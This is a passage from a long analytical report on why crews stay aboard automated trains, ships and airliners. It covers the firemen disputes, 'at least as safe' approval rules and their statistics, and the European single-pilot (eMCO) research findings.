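The commission also looked at trains that already ran without firemen. One remote line in Quebec and Labrador used none, even on ore trains of up to 16,000 tons. For more than half a century, the New York Central had run electric passenger trains out of Grand Central Station with one operator in the leading cab, and it now ran 500 to 600 of them a day. Canadian Pacific's self-propelled passenger cars had covered 4.2 million miles with 0.47 accidents per million miles, a rate as good as that of its other trains. That rate is less impressive than it sounds because it is based on only two accidents.

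The commissioners concluded unanimously that Canadian Pacific's freight and yard diesels did not need firemen for safety or any other reason, according to Canadian Pacific's summary of the report. The union went on strike again. A press article reprinted by the railway history site OKthePK reported that fewer than a hundred jobs were at stake, all held by junior firemen, and that even labour spokesmen privately thought the union's case was weak. But the union was international and may have feared how a defeat would affect its far more numerous members in the United States.

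In the United States, a presidential commission reached much the same conclusion in 1962. When the unions still refused to give way, Congress ordered binding arbitration for the first time in peacetime. Time magazine presented the dispute as a fight against "featherbedding", or spreading out work to create jobs, and reported that the arbitrators considered almost all the 33,000 freight and yard firemen unnecessary. The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported that the award would remove 90 percent of the jobs and that both union members of the panel dissented.

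The arbitrators did not accept the charge of featherbedding, that firemen were paid to do nothing. In passages quoted by Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), they found no evidence for it and said that firemen clearly performed useful services. But they thought these services not essential enough to justify a fireman on every engine. The head brakeman was usually in the cab of a freight train anyway. For yard engines, the D.C. Circuit noted in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969) that the award required a railway to have a dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver collapses, before it could remove the fireman. The union could also choose 10 percent of crews to keep their firemen, on grounds of safety or excessive work. So the first explanation was partly right about the firemen. They did real work, but other people and a fairly simple device could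 cover most of it.

### What happened after the firemen left

The railroads eliminated about 18,000 jobs under the award. In 1970 the union was trying to get many of them back, and it gave Emergency Board No. 177 statistical evidence linking a rise in accident rates to the loss of firemen. The railroads replied that the changes had little or nothing to do with who was in the cab. The board found the union's new evidence too weak to overturn the conclusions of earlier panels, but it published no accident figures, so readers can't check that judgment from its report.

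Those figures would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the railroads had introduced other new technology over the same six years. Comparing crews with and without firemen would also have been misleading, because the union had chosen the crews with the most dangerous jobs or the heaviest workloads to keep theirs. The union had a strong incentive to find a large increase in danger and still failed to convince a neutral board, so a large increase is unlikely, though a small one is possible.

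The union also raised a problem that had taken time to appear. Railroads had promoted engineers from among the firemen, and the union presented data on a shortage of engineers since the cuts. The board recommended a training programme and a new job combining the work of fireman and brakeman. Existing firemen would keep their protection, and the separate fireman's job would disappear as they left. Firemen on passenger trains were not part of the dispute.

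The railroads had as much at stake as the union. They had saved more than $1 billion in six years. They estimated that restoring the 18,000 jobs would raise the annual cost of firemen from $179 million to $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income in 1969. Anyone who discounts the union's safety evidence because its members wanted to keep their jobs should be equally wary of the railroads' evidence.

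The same is true of current disputes. Railway Age's *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size* describes arbitration awards that require a conductors' union to bargain with several large American freight railroads over the two-person crew. In aviation, a pilots' union protects its members' jobs, while a manufacturer with a one-pilot airliner could offer airlines a smaller wage bill. Pilots also have a personal interest in safety that the manufacturer's managers lack, because they will be on board if the aircraft crashes.

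### What would turn the accusation into evidence

An argument isn't wrong just because someone gains from it. The Canadian commission had better evidence because it checked the union's claims at the places in question and looked at railways that already ran without firemen.

The commission's report also compares how two railways staffed self-propelled passenger cars. Canadian Pacific ran them without firemen, alone or with up to seven coupled together. The New York Central ran similar cars without firemen when they travelled singly, but had to add one when two were coupled, because their combined weight exceeded the 90,000-pound limit in the American agreements. The difference in crews came from these agreements, and the commission found no safety reason for the weight limit.

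The firemen's case is good evidence that interests and the agreements they produce can keep a person on board, or bring one back, when safety doesn't require it. It is much weaker evidence of status quo bias, because the union leaders knew what they wanted and the managers had decided by 1954 that the firemen were unnecessary.

Researchers could test for bias using the method of the Harvard health-plan study, treating new metro lines like new employees. A city that opens its first metro has no drivers to keep. If new lines usually ran unstaffed while older lines with the same equipment kept their attendants, that would suggest bias. The equipment would have to match, since an old line that lacks platform doors, or whose trains have doors in different places, may keep its staff because conversion is expensive. Where the attendants also have a strong union, researchers would need to include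 old lines with weak unions, or they would mistake bargaining power for bias.

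## The case that the rule “as safe as today” pulls designs back

A metro could keep its attendants even if nobody there was biased and no union objected. It needs approval to run trains without them, and usually has to prove that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the old one. If it can't, the attendants stay, whether or not they make the trains safer.

### How the present crew becomes the specification

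If a manufacturer wants airlines to fly the cruise with one pilot at the controls, the regulator compares the proposal with two-pilot flights, which European rules now require. The manufacturer has to work out what the second pilot contributes and show that something else will provide it. In the outline of its eMCO rulemaking, EASA lists what the new arrangement would need, including workload relief, help with decisions, a way to cope if a pilot is incapacitated, and protection against security threats.

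If the manufacturer has no equipment for an item on the list, it can develop some and prove that it works, or give the job to a person. Using a person is often easier, because the regulator already has licences, training standards and decades of experience for people who do that job. If enough gaps need somebody awake and ready, the design ends up with a second pilot again, or with someone on the ground doing the second pilot's work. This can happen even if nobody believes the second pilot was necessary, because a person may be the only substitute whose safety the manufacturer can prove in time.

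The process for ships is similar but more formal. Under the IMO code for autonomous ships, the safety certificate comes with a "regulatory gap analysis" and a summary of who or what performs each task. The preamble acknowledges that earlier IMO rules assumed a minimum crew on board. But the code also requires human oversight and control as a separate objective. An unsupervised ship would fail that objective even if its owner proved it as safe as a crewed one, so the return of a captain under the code is weak evidence that the "as safe as today" rule pulls designs back.

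### Who has to prove it

In all three industries the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the change, so doubt counts against them. EASA says it will approve eMCO only "once the agency is convinced" that such flights are at least as safe as today's, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*.

American rules give applicants slightly more room. Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Petition For Exemption Guide*, someone who wants an exemption must explain why it would not adversely affect safety, or how it would provide a level of safety at least equal to that of the existing rule. The standard is stricter for space launches. Under the FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), an applicant who wants to depart from a requirement must "clearly and convincingly" demonstrate that the alternative is equivalent.

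French railways follow the GAME principle (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent"). A 2003 decree requires the overall safety of every new metro or tram system, and of every modification to an existing one, to at least match the existing level or that of existing systems with comparable services. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011), guidance from the state's technical service for guided transport, explains how to demonstrate this. The project's promoters make the case, an approved independent assessor evaluates it, and the state decides. An existing French system is easier to use as a reference, because STRMTG presumes it is acceptable unless evidence, such as its operating record, reveals a shortcoming.

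How much the rule holds back a new design depends heavily on which existing system is used as the reference. A new unattended metro can be compared with one already in service, provided that the two do similar work in similar conditions. The rule should therefore hold back the first unattended metro much more than the tenth. A manufacturer of large airliners has no one-pilot airliner in service to use as a reference.

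For ships, the "submitter", usually acting for the owner or builder, seeks approval from the country whose flag the ship flies. IMO's *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013) state that a submitter should not normally replace a safety feature of the design with an operating procedure. The French railway rule gives designers a more direct way to bring back a human, because STRMTG accepts that a special operating or maintenance measure can make a structural weakness acceptable. For example, a railway with no equipment to detect people on the track might propose having a member of staff watch for them.

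### Thirty million hours without an accident

When accidents are rare, it takes far too long to prove that a new design is safe by running it and counting the accidents.

Suppose fatal accidents happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The probability of having none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). If *r* equals 3/*n*, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. A design with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of avoiding a fatal accident for that long. Statisticians therefore take 3/*n* as the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after *n* hours without a fatal accident. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, if none of *n* patients in a trial has a particular reaction, the upper bound on its probability is 3/*n*.

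If the baseline were, for illustration, one fatal accident per 10 million flight hours, airlines would need 30 million hours without a fatal accident to bring the upper bound on the accident rate down to that level. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would fly 400,000 hours a year and take 75 years to reach that total.

Even then, a design exactly as safe as the old one would almost certainly fail. It would average three fatal accidents over 30 million hours, with only a 5 percent chance of having none. A design ten times safer would have a 74 percent chance of having none. A single accident would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 119 years. In practice, a design must be much safer than the old one to have a good chance of passing a test that nominally requires only equal safety.

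The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that this assumption may not hold for self-driving cars when their software or surroundings change. On a strict view, an airline that updated its software after ten years would have to start counting again.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe. A fleet of 100, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to demonstrate an acceptable rate for those. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the cars would need 8.8 billion miles,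 which would take the same fleet 400 years.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. The contributor calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Similarly, 1,000 aircraft could fly 30 million hours in seven and a half years. But the manufacturer needs approval before airlines can fly that many, and if the design were dangerous, more people would die before anyone noticed.

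The equipment that would replace a pilot could face an even harder test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from the rate at which testers found and fixed bugs in six programs. Testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, to find the last bug that had to be fixed.

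### Why regulators argue function by function

Because nobody can wait 75 years, regulators examine a design in parts. STRMTG considers a purely numerical proof inappropriate for a whole transport system because too many factors are involved. It works from a list of feared events, such as collisions and derailments, and expects a justification for each.

The French method favours familiar designs because an engineer who copies an existing arrangement can usually avoid a full safety study. For each part of the system, engineers first look for a regulation that applies, and then for a recognised technical standard. If they find neither, they may compare the part with one already in use under similar conditions. They must carry out a dedicated safety study covering every feared event only if nothing comparable exists.

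STRMTG also distinguishes collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, from individual ones, such as a train hitting someone, and the method doesn't let a railway offset a higher collective risk with a lower individual one. A hypothetical automated line might save five people a year from being hit by trains but cause one more death a year in fires, because evacuation would be slower without staff. It would not pass, even though it would save four lives a year overall. The railway would have to fix the evacuation problem, and the obvious way is to put an attendant on each train.

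Working from a list can make the rule too lenient as well as too strict. If drivers do something that no regulator or designer has thought to list, such as recognising false alarms by where they occur, a design can meet every requirement without replacing that work, and a railway can then remove an attendant it needs.

### Not shown to be safe, and shown to be unsafe

EASA concluded that eMCO's equivalence to two-pilot flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. This was a judgment about the available evidence, not a finding that eMCO would cause more accidents.

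These two conclusions can differ greatly. If the fleet of 100 aircraft flew for seven and a half years, or 3 million hours, without a fatal accident, the upper bound on its fatal accident rate would be one per million hours, ten times the baseline. That record is compatible with a design ten times as dangerous as today's and with one that never crashes, so a regulator who insisted on this kind of proof would have to refuse approval.

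Two fatal accidents in those 3 million hours would be fairly strong evidence that the new design was worse, because a design as safe as the baseline would have only about a 4 percent chance of two or more. With a fleet of this size, accident records could show within a few years that a design was very dangerous, but it would take decades to show that a safe one was safe. Regulators who rely on accident records will refuse many good designs along with the bad ones, so a refusal on these grounds is little evidence of whether the old crew was needed.

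### Is the rule reasonable?

The main defence of the rule is that some mistakes are irreversible. If a regulator wrongly rejects a safe design, the manufacturer can apply again, but if the regulator wrongly accepts a dangerous one, nothing can undo the deaths. This is a strong argument against changing a whole fleet at once, but a weaker one against a small trial that stops at the first sign of trouble.

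Existing arrangements may also have features, added after accidents over the decades, whose reasons nobody remembers. Asking the designer to account for everything the crew does can recover those reasons. It makes sense for the designer to be responsible for that work, since they know the new system best and stand to gain from its approval.

Prescriptive rules could be worse for innovators than an equivalence test. If a regulation requires two pilots, an applicant with one pilot fails however good the evidence is. IMO presents its equivalence procedure as a way to approve designs that prescriptive regulations would otherwise hold back. When a ship or aircraft keeps its crew, the prescriptive rule may be a bigger reason than the equivalence test.

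Critics can object that the test leaves out the benefits of change. The French method explicitly excludes the lives that a new metro would save by drawing people out of their cars. STRMTG argues that counting them would inevitably make future rail systems less safe. Excluding them protects passengers on the new line, but not people who die on the road because the line was too expensive to build. If unstaffed trains made the line affordable, a regulator trying to minimise total deaths could reasonably accept trains slightly less safe than the existing ones.

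Another objection, which is only partly fair, is that the two-pilot crew never passed the test itself. Nobody had to prove in advance, to today's statistical standard, that two pilots were as safe as three. But two-pilot airliners have since made hundreds of millions of flights, and that record measures the safety of the whole operation better than any application for approval could. It doesn't measure how much the second pilot contributes, so the test favors keeping the second pilot without evidence of how much safety that pilot adds.

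The test also gets harder to pass as flying gets safer. If airlines halve their accident rate, the next applicant needs twice as many accident-free flight hours to show that its design is as safe. Kalra and Paddock made a similar point about cars, whose safety becomes harder to measure as they improve.

Some statisticians object to using the rule of three for decisions at all. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that deliberately pessimistic bounds can backfire in later calculations, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and use all the available information. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities and can make comparisons between options incoherent. For example, if one design has flown 3 million hours and another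 30 million, both without an accident, the first design's upper bound is ten times higher only because it has flown less.

### Ways out

Engineers can shorten the wait by counting evidence other than clean hours. Suppose they have checked a design so thoroughly that they are 90 percent confident it meets the baseline of one fatal accident per 10 million hours, and they think that if it doesn't, it is ten times as dangerous as the baseline. After 3 million clean hours, by Bayes' theorem, their confidence rises to more than 99 percent. That is a tenth of the time the rule of three requires.

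The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the engineers assume a bad design would be. If it would be only twice as dangerous as the baseline, the same 3 million clean hours raise their confidence from 90 to just 92 percent. Clean hours can rule out a much more dangerous design fairly quickly, but ruling out a modest increase in risk takes many more of them.

Researchers on self-driving cars have developed "conservative Bayesian inference" to guard against convenient assumptions. They state only the prior beliefs they can support, then calculate with the least favourable assumptions consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that even limited prior knowledge can support useful claims. But very demanding safety targets need very strong prior beliefs, which are hard to justify for a system based on machine learning. *Assessing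 the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests pairing the machine-learning system with a simpler safety system that is sufficient to avoid accidents and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A design with such a safety system doesn't need a person as its backup.

Staged approval lets the evidence grow along with the risk. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer starts with a limited deployment and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next. The IMO code allows something similar at sea. If a ship's individual systems have already passed their tests, a country can give it a provisional certificate to operate for a set period in a set area while its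 owner tests it. The ship should have extra protection during the trial, which could mean operating it in a different mode from its intended final one.

IMO is introducing the code in stages. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code has applied on a voluntary basis since 1 July 2026, and countries will have an "experience-building phase" before IMO makes it mandatory. IMO expects to adopt the mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

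A trial with a crew on board shows only how safe the ship is with a crew, unless the owner records when the crew intervenes. Without those records, the trial could run for years and never produce the evidence needed to end it, so the temporary crew would stay on permanently.

Evidence from one setting can support a claim about another only under certain conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car completes 200 test scenarios in a new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the car's safety from 84 to about 90 percent. But the new setting is easier, with adverse conditions in 9 percent of scenarios instead of 14. Going from two pilots to one makes the automation's job harder, so failure-free flights with two pilots would be a less reliable guide to safety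 with one.

A regulator can also grant an exemption partly to collect the missing data, as the FAA did for some business jets flown by one pilot. These flights provide evidence that no trial with a full crew could. How useful that evidence is depends on how many hours the exempted aircraft fly and whether their pilots and routes resemble those of ordinary service.

The most direct way to keep designers from copying the old crew is to set a safety target for the whole system and let them decide how to meet it. IMO already permits this as an alternative to comparison with existing ships. Whoever submits the design analyses its risks and compares them with overall criteria. For risks that are neither negligible nor intolerable, a cost-benefit analysis identifies which further precautions are worthwhile. A designer could then accept a weakness in one function in return for larger gains elsewhere,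 though someone would still have to estimate the risks of a ship that has never sailed.

These remedies also offer a way to find out how often the rule keeps people on board. Researchers could follow applications that regulators turned down for lack of data and see what happened once the data existed. The rule was the obstacle if operators then removed the crew without changing the equipment, but not if they had permission and kept the crew anyway.

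## Whether equipment can replace the second pilot: the European reduced-crew study

EASA based its conclusion about eMCO on a research project that compared one pilot with two, task by task. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed to the agency that one pilot fly the cruise while the other slept. They argued that the automation already in the cockpit made this possible for long stretches. The European Commission paid for the project, EASA managed it, and the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led the research.

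Under the plan the researchers tested, the resting pilot leaves the controls for up to 150 minutes. That includes time to wake up, recover from grogginess and hear a briefing from the pilot flying. Airliners already fly with one alert pilot for shorter periods, since European guidance lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and either pilot may leave to use the toilet. eMCO would make such periods longer and more routine.

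Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined what the second pilot contributes in 25 situations, including an engine failure, a fuel leak and a call from air traffic control, and whether anything else could supply it. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the experiment on sleep and fatigue, which used an Airbus A320 simulator. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the experiment on workload and decisions, which used an A350 simulator.

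| | A320 experiment | A350 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 5 | 9 |
| Pilot left alone | Captain | Usually the first officer |
| Did the resting pilot sleep? | Yes, in the cockpit seat | No |
| Emergency | Engine fire | Sick passenger; double hydraulic failure |
| Comparison crews with no eMCO segment | None | None |

### Noticing that a pilot is ill or asleep

Sudden medical collapse is rare. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites American research that puts the rate at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. Tiredness is far more common. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) describes a survey with 6,300 usable responses, in which pilots reported noticing "subtle incapacitation" in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours.

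The survey didn't define "subtle", so many of these cases were probably drowsiness. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited partly through pilot unions. But even if the true rate were a hundredth of the reported one, a pilot would still notice a drowsy or distracted colleague more than 40 times as often as a collapsed one.

In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, averaging 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen use this average as the standard that a replacement should meet, although a single experiment that old is weak evidence for a safety requirement. Still, a second pilot can see that a colleague is sweating or making illogical inputs and can ask what is wrong, which are hard abilities to build into a machine.

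Roelen and colleagues reviewed heart-rate monitors, eye trackers, skin sensors and two ways of measuring brain activity, and found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Chest electrodes measure the heart accurately, but pilots would have to wear them. Cameras are less of a nuisance, but changing light and sunglasses can interfere with them. A very sensitive alarm gives too many false alarms, but one set to avoid them may not go off until the pilot has been asleep for several minutes.

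Boeing already offers a system that displays a message when nobody has used certain cockpit controls for a set time. But during the cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls. The aircraft could prompt the pilot to respond at intervals, as some trains do, but designers would have to avoid false alarms and interruptions to other work.

Some of the obstacles are social and legal. Zon and Roelen rule out electrodes and body thermometers because they expect pilots to reject them, and European privacy law restricts the use of medical data. Pilots' refusal to wear a sensor would help keep the second pilot in the cockpit, even if the sensor worked and could improve safety.

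One proposed remedy would bring back a human by having a member of the cabin crew enter the cockpit about every 15 minutes to check on the pilot. A manufacturer also suggested regular checks like these. While the second pilot slept, a flight attendant would take over part of that pilot's job as an onboard monitor.

The attendant would be a poor substitute. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment between checks, an average of seven and a half minutes would pass before anyone looked in, five times as long as in the 1971 experiment. An attendant might also miss confused behaviour, and asking the same questions at every visit would make the answers less informative. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

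Slow detection during the cruise may do little harm if the autopilot can keep the aircraft safe for ten minutes with nobody in control. Zon and Roelen ask for both detection as good as a colleague's and an automatic system that keeps the aircraft safe until the resting pilot takes over. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that a better automatic system should make up for slower detection.

That argument doesn't cover a pilot who is able to fly but intends harm. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. eMCO would leave one pilot alone for much longer, and if the rest area were outside the cockpit, the resting pilot might be unable to get back in.

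### Catching a lone pilot's mistakes

Zon and Roelen conclude that in ten of the 25 situations, eMCO would need a system or procedure to replace the second pilot's cross-check or help the lone pilot do it. Software can check predictable tasks, but they found nothing that could check every decision. The lone pilot would have to check their own work, and a pilot who has misunderstood a situation may misunderstand it again.

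In the A350 experiment, a passenger on a simulated flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely place to divert. One of the nine pilots flying alone overlooked the closure and headed for Lisbon. He realised his mistake only when he explained his decision to the captain, who had returned from the rest period. The crew went to Faro instead. The mistake would have added only a few minutes to the flight.

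A second pilot might not have prevented it. In another crew, the returning captain first chose Lisbon without noticing the closure. Software that compared nearby airports by weather, runway length and the aircraft's faults might have warned both of them. Several of the pilots asked for a system like that.

Each crew flew two scenarios, making 18 runs. In eight, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crews later changed four of those choices. Niedermeier and Buch call these changes corrections, but not all of them clearly improved safety. Two crews switched to London, about an hour farther away, although two hydraulic systems had failed and the aircraft was displaying an instruction to land as soon as possible. They had calculated the landing distance without using reverse thrust, which still worked and would have let them stop on a shorter runway.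 Niedermeier and Buch could not tell whether this was deliberate caution or an oversight.

Another lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic fault. He noticed because this set off a second alarm, and he switched it back on.

The pilots disagreed about how hard it was to work alone. Two of the nine rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure at the maximum of 10, and two rated it at zero. Several said the same failure would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus with less automation.

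### Waking the other pilot

The resting pilot may not be fit to help straight away. Sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, and people are poor at judging when they have recovered from it.

Pilots given a fixed recovery period after a break may not observe it. In the A350 experiment, the rules barred returning pilots from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, but pilots broke them in 11 of the 18 runs. This did no harm because none of the pilots had slept; they had spent the break in a briefing room or coffee bar. But a captain who has just woken up may be just as unwilling to sit and watch, since the captain remains responsible for the flight.

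A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. Zon and Roelen doubt that a sleeping pilot could wake up, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time. They assume that an eMCO aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, so the flight wouldn't necessarily depend on the sleeping pilot. The danger is greatest if the pilot flying also fails to put on a mask in time, because then neither pilot can take over.

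The A320 experiment gave more encouraging results. Crews arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours of sleep. The first officer slept in the cockpit seat while the captain flew. For three of the five crews, the researchers ended the rest period after 67 minutes by announcing that the destination airport had closed, then simulated an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the full 150-minute rest period and faced the same fire 40 minutes later.

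The interrupted crews released the first fire extinguisher after 1.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.0 minutes for the others. They took longer to clear the fire warning (6.1 minutes compared with 2.3), mainly because one crew took 11 minutes. But clearing the warning isn't urgent. Fischer and colleagues concluded that sleep inertia had not slowed the crews' response.

This is weak evidence that waking a pilot is safe. The experiment compared three crews with two, and both groups had flown an eMCO segment, so the results don't show how an ordinary crew would have done. Because of the airport announcement, the first officer was also already awake when the fire started. Fischer and colleagues measured speed, which sleep inertia usually affects less than accuracy. One of the three woken pilots considered himself unfit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs. Another captain said that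 after the airport closed, he had worked more slowly to give his colleague time to wake up.

### Staying awake alone

Fatigue in the pilot who stays awake may be just as much of a problem. Four of the five captains in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that in an emergency, an exhausted pilot at the controls might be more dangerous than a groggy one who had just woken up.

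Some of this fatigue came from the early start. The experiment's rules also made it harder to stay alert, because the captains could not have coffee or food. They avoided moving around or calling the cabin so they wouldn't wake their colleagues. The study had no comparison crew, so Fischer's team couldn't say how much of the fatigue and boredom came from being alone.

Leaving one pilot alone for two and a half hours also creates a more mundane problem, because healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average. Under eMCO, the pilot flying would have to stay strapped in. If that pilot urgently needed the toilet, the resting pilot could end up in charge of the aircraft having barely woken up. The pilots in the A320 experiment thought this might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

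Shorter segments would help, but they would also leave less time for sleep. In the A320 experiment, a 150-minute segment left 130 minutes for sleep after allowing 20 minutes for recovery, and the two pilots who completed it slept for 99 minutes on average. A 90-minute segment would leave 70 minutes. Since the pilots took about 14 minutes to fall asleep, they would probably sleep for less than an hour.

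Pilots may also hesitate to wake a colleague. In the sick-passenger scenario, five of the nine lone pilots waited until a doctor on board called for an immediate landing before bringing the captain back. Those who did so earlier tended to have a lighter workload. Pilots feared they would feel more pressure to wait if airlines used eMCO to schedule longer flights, because cutting a colleague's rest short could mean the crew was no longer allowed to continue to the destination.

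### How strong the evidence is

The project set out to test whether eMCO could provide "an equivalent level of safety" to normal crew operations. Zon and Roelen concluded that this "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA's version of the finding added the words "within the limits of the research".

These experiments can reveal a hazard, but they can't measure how often it would occur or how much more often than with two pilots. Fischer and colleagues recruited only five crews in ten months, half the number they wanted. They didn't pay the pilots, and eMCO was a sensitive subject in the industry. In the A350 experiment, one pilot among nine crews chose a closed airport, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 50 percent.

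Manufacturers also withheld details of the equipment they were developing. For example, they told the researchers that eMCO aircraft would have systems to monitor pilots, but not what these consisted of or how well they detected incapacitation. Zon and Roelen repeatedly say that they could not estimate how effective systems they had not seen would be. The study is therefore good evidence that today's cockpits lack replacements for some of the second pilot's work, but weak evidence about what manufacturers could build.

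An American study had the comparison group that the European experiments lacked. In 2017, Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA reported a study, run with the FAA in a Boeing 737-800 simulator, that compared two-pilot crews, reduced crews in which one pilot rested for part of the flight, and pilots flying alone. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and rated their safety and performance as significantly worse. Pilots still overcame the simulated failures in every crew arrangement.

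These results suggest that one pilot can usually cope with an equipment failure, but with less spare capacity. They don't show whether the second pilot matters in cases too rare to turn up in a simulator study. The 737 is also an older design than the A350, so workload could be lower in a cockpit built for one pilot, but that would not help if the pilot collapsed.

### One pilot for the whole flight

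Under SiPO, there would be no sleeping colleague to wake if the pilot became incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American data on pilot incapacitation from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights there were 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. In charter and other on-demand flying there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

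This is better evidence for keeping a second pilot than the pilots' union's count of 50 million events, because it includes flights without one. But it doesn't show that only another pilot could have saved those aircraft, since some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot stops responding or a passenger presses a button.

Medical standards for airline pilots depend on a colleague being present. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may have about a 1 percent chance of becoming incapacitated in a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The usual calculation assumes that about a tenth of a one-hour flight is so critical that a collapse could cause a crash, and that the other pilot would fail to save the aircraft in one in 100 such cases. Multiplying one in a million by a tenth and by a hundredth gives one crash per billion flight hours. Equipment that replaced the second pilot would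 need to succeed 99 times out of 100 to match that rate.

The critical periods are mostly near the ground, which is one reason manufacturers proposed starting with the cruise. For SiPO, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that detection would have to be almost instant and that the aircraft would have to be able to complete the flight and land by itself. The remaining pilot would mostly monitor the automation and make decisions when something unexpected happened.

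They also consider giving the second pilot's work to someone else, on board or on the ground. A flight attendant, an air marshal or an off-duty pilot could serve as a backup operator on board, but someone suitable would have to be on every flight and keep in practice. A ground operator could look after several aircraft and help one when needed, if the radio link was secure and reliable. If each aircraft had its own ground operator throughout the flight, the airline would employ as many people as before and communication would be harder. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck see no benefit in that over an ordinary two-pilot crew.

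### Smart cockpits and postponed plans

In June 2021, Reuters reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on Project Connect, a plan to certify the A350 for one pilot during the high-altitude cruise, with passenger flights from 2025. European regulators did not approve such flights in time, and the two-pilot rule remains in force. In a December 2022 presentation, Airbus said its design aims for eMCO included managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload and allowing safe toilet breaks. These aims closely match the gaps that Zon and Roelen later identified.

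EASA has redirected its rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the change appeared in the January 2025 edition of the agency's aviation safety plan. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, took the study's results to mean that single-pilot airliners had stalled for now.

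EASA's longer-term idea is a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's alertness and protects against security threats. EASA will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves its value in normal two-pilot flying. This is a sensible way to test an incapacitation monitor, because airlines could compare each alarm with what the other pilot noticed and count missed cases and false alarms. But two-pilot flights can't show how well a pilot catches their own mistakes or stays awake after two hours alone.

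The economic case for eMCO is also uncertain. Its purpose is to let long-haul flights carry fewer pilots, but Zon and Roelen, who assumed that limits on working hours would stay the same, expected no savings to offset the cost of new equipment and training. Airlines would gain much more if regulators allowed longer duty periods, but these would also make flights more dependent on pilots getting uninterrupted rest.

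The findings mainly support the explanation that people on board do work that nothing yet replaces, most clearly noticing when a pilot is drowsy and checking unusual decisions. The safety rule also contributed, because it requires the applicant to supply the evidence, and manufacturers kept much of theirs private. There is little sign of status quo bias, although pilots' objections to sensors may help keep two pilots in the cockpit.

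A larger simulator trial would help settle how much the second pilot adds. It would compare ordinary crews with eMCO crews in cockpits that have the new equipment, with pilots actually sleeping at night and independent judges assessing each decision. If lone pilots made a serious error in 10 percent of runs and two-pilot crews in 5 percent, researchers would need more than 400 runs with each type of crew for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

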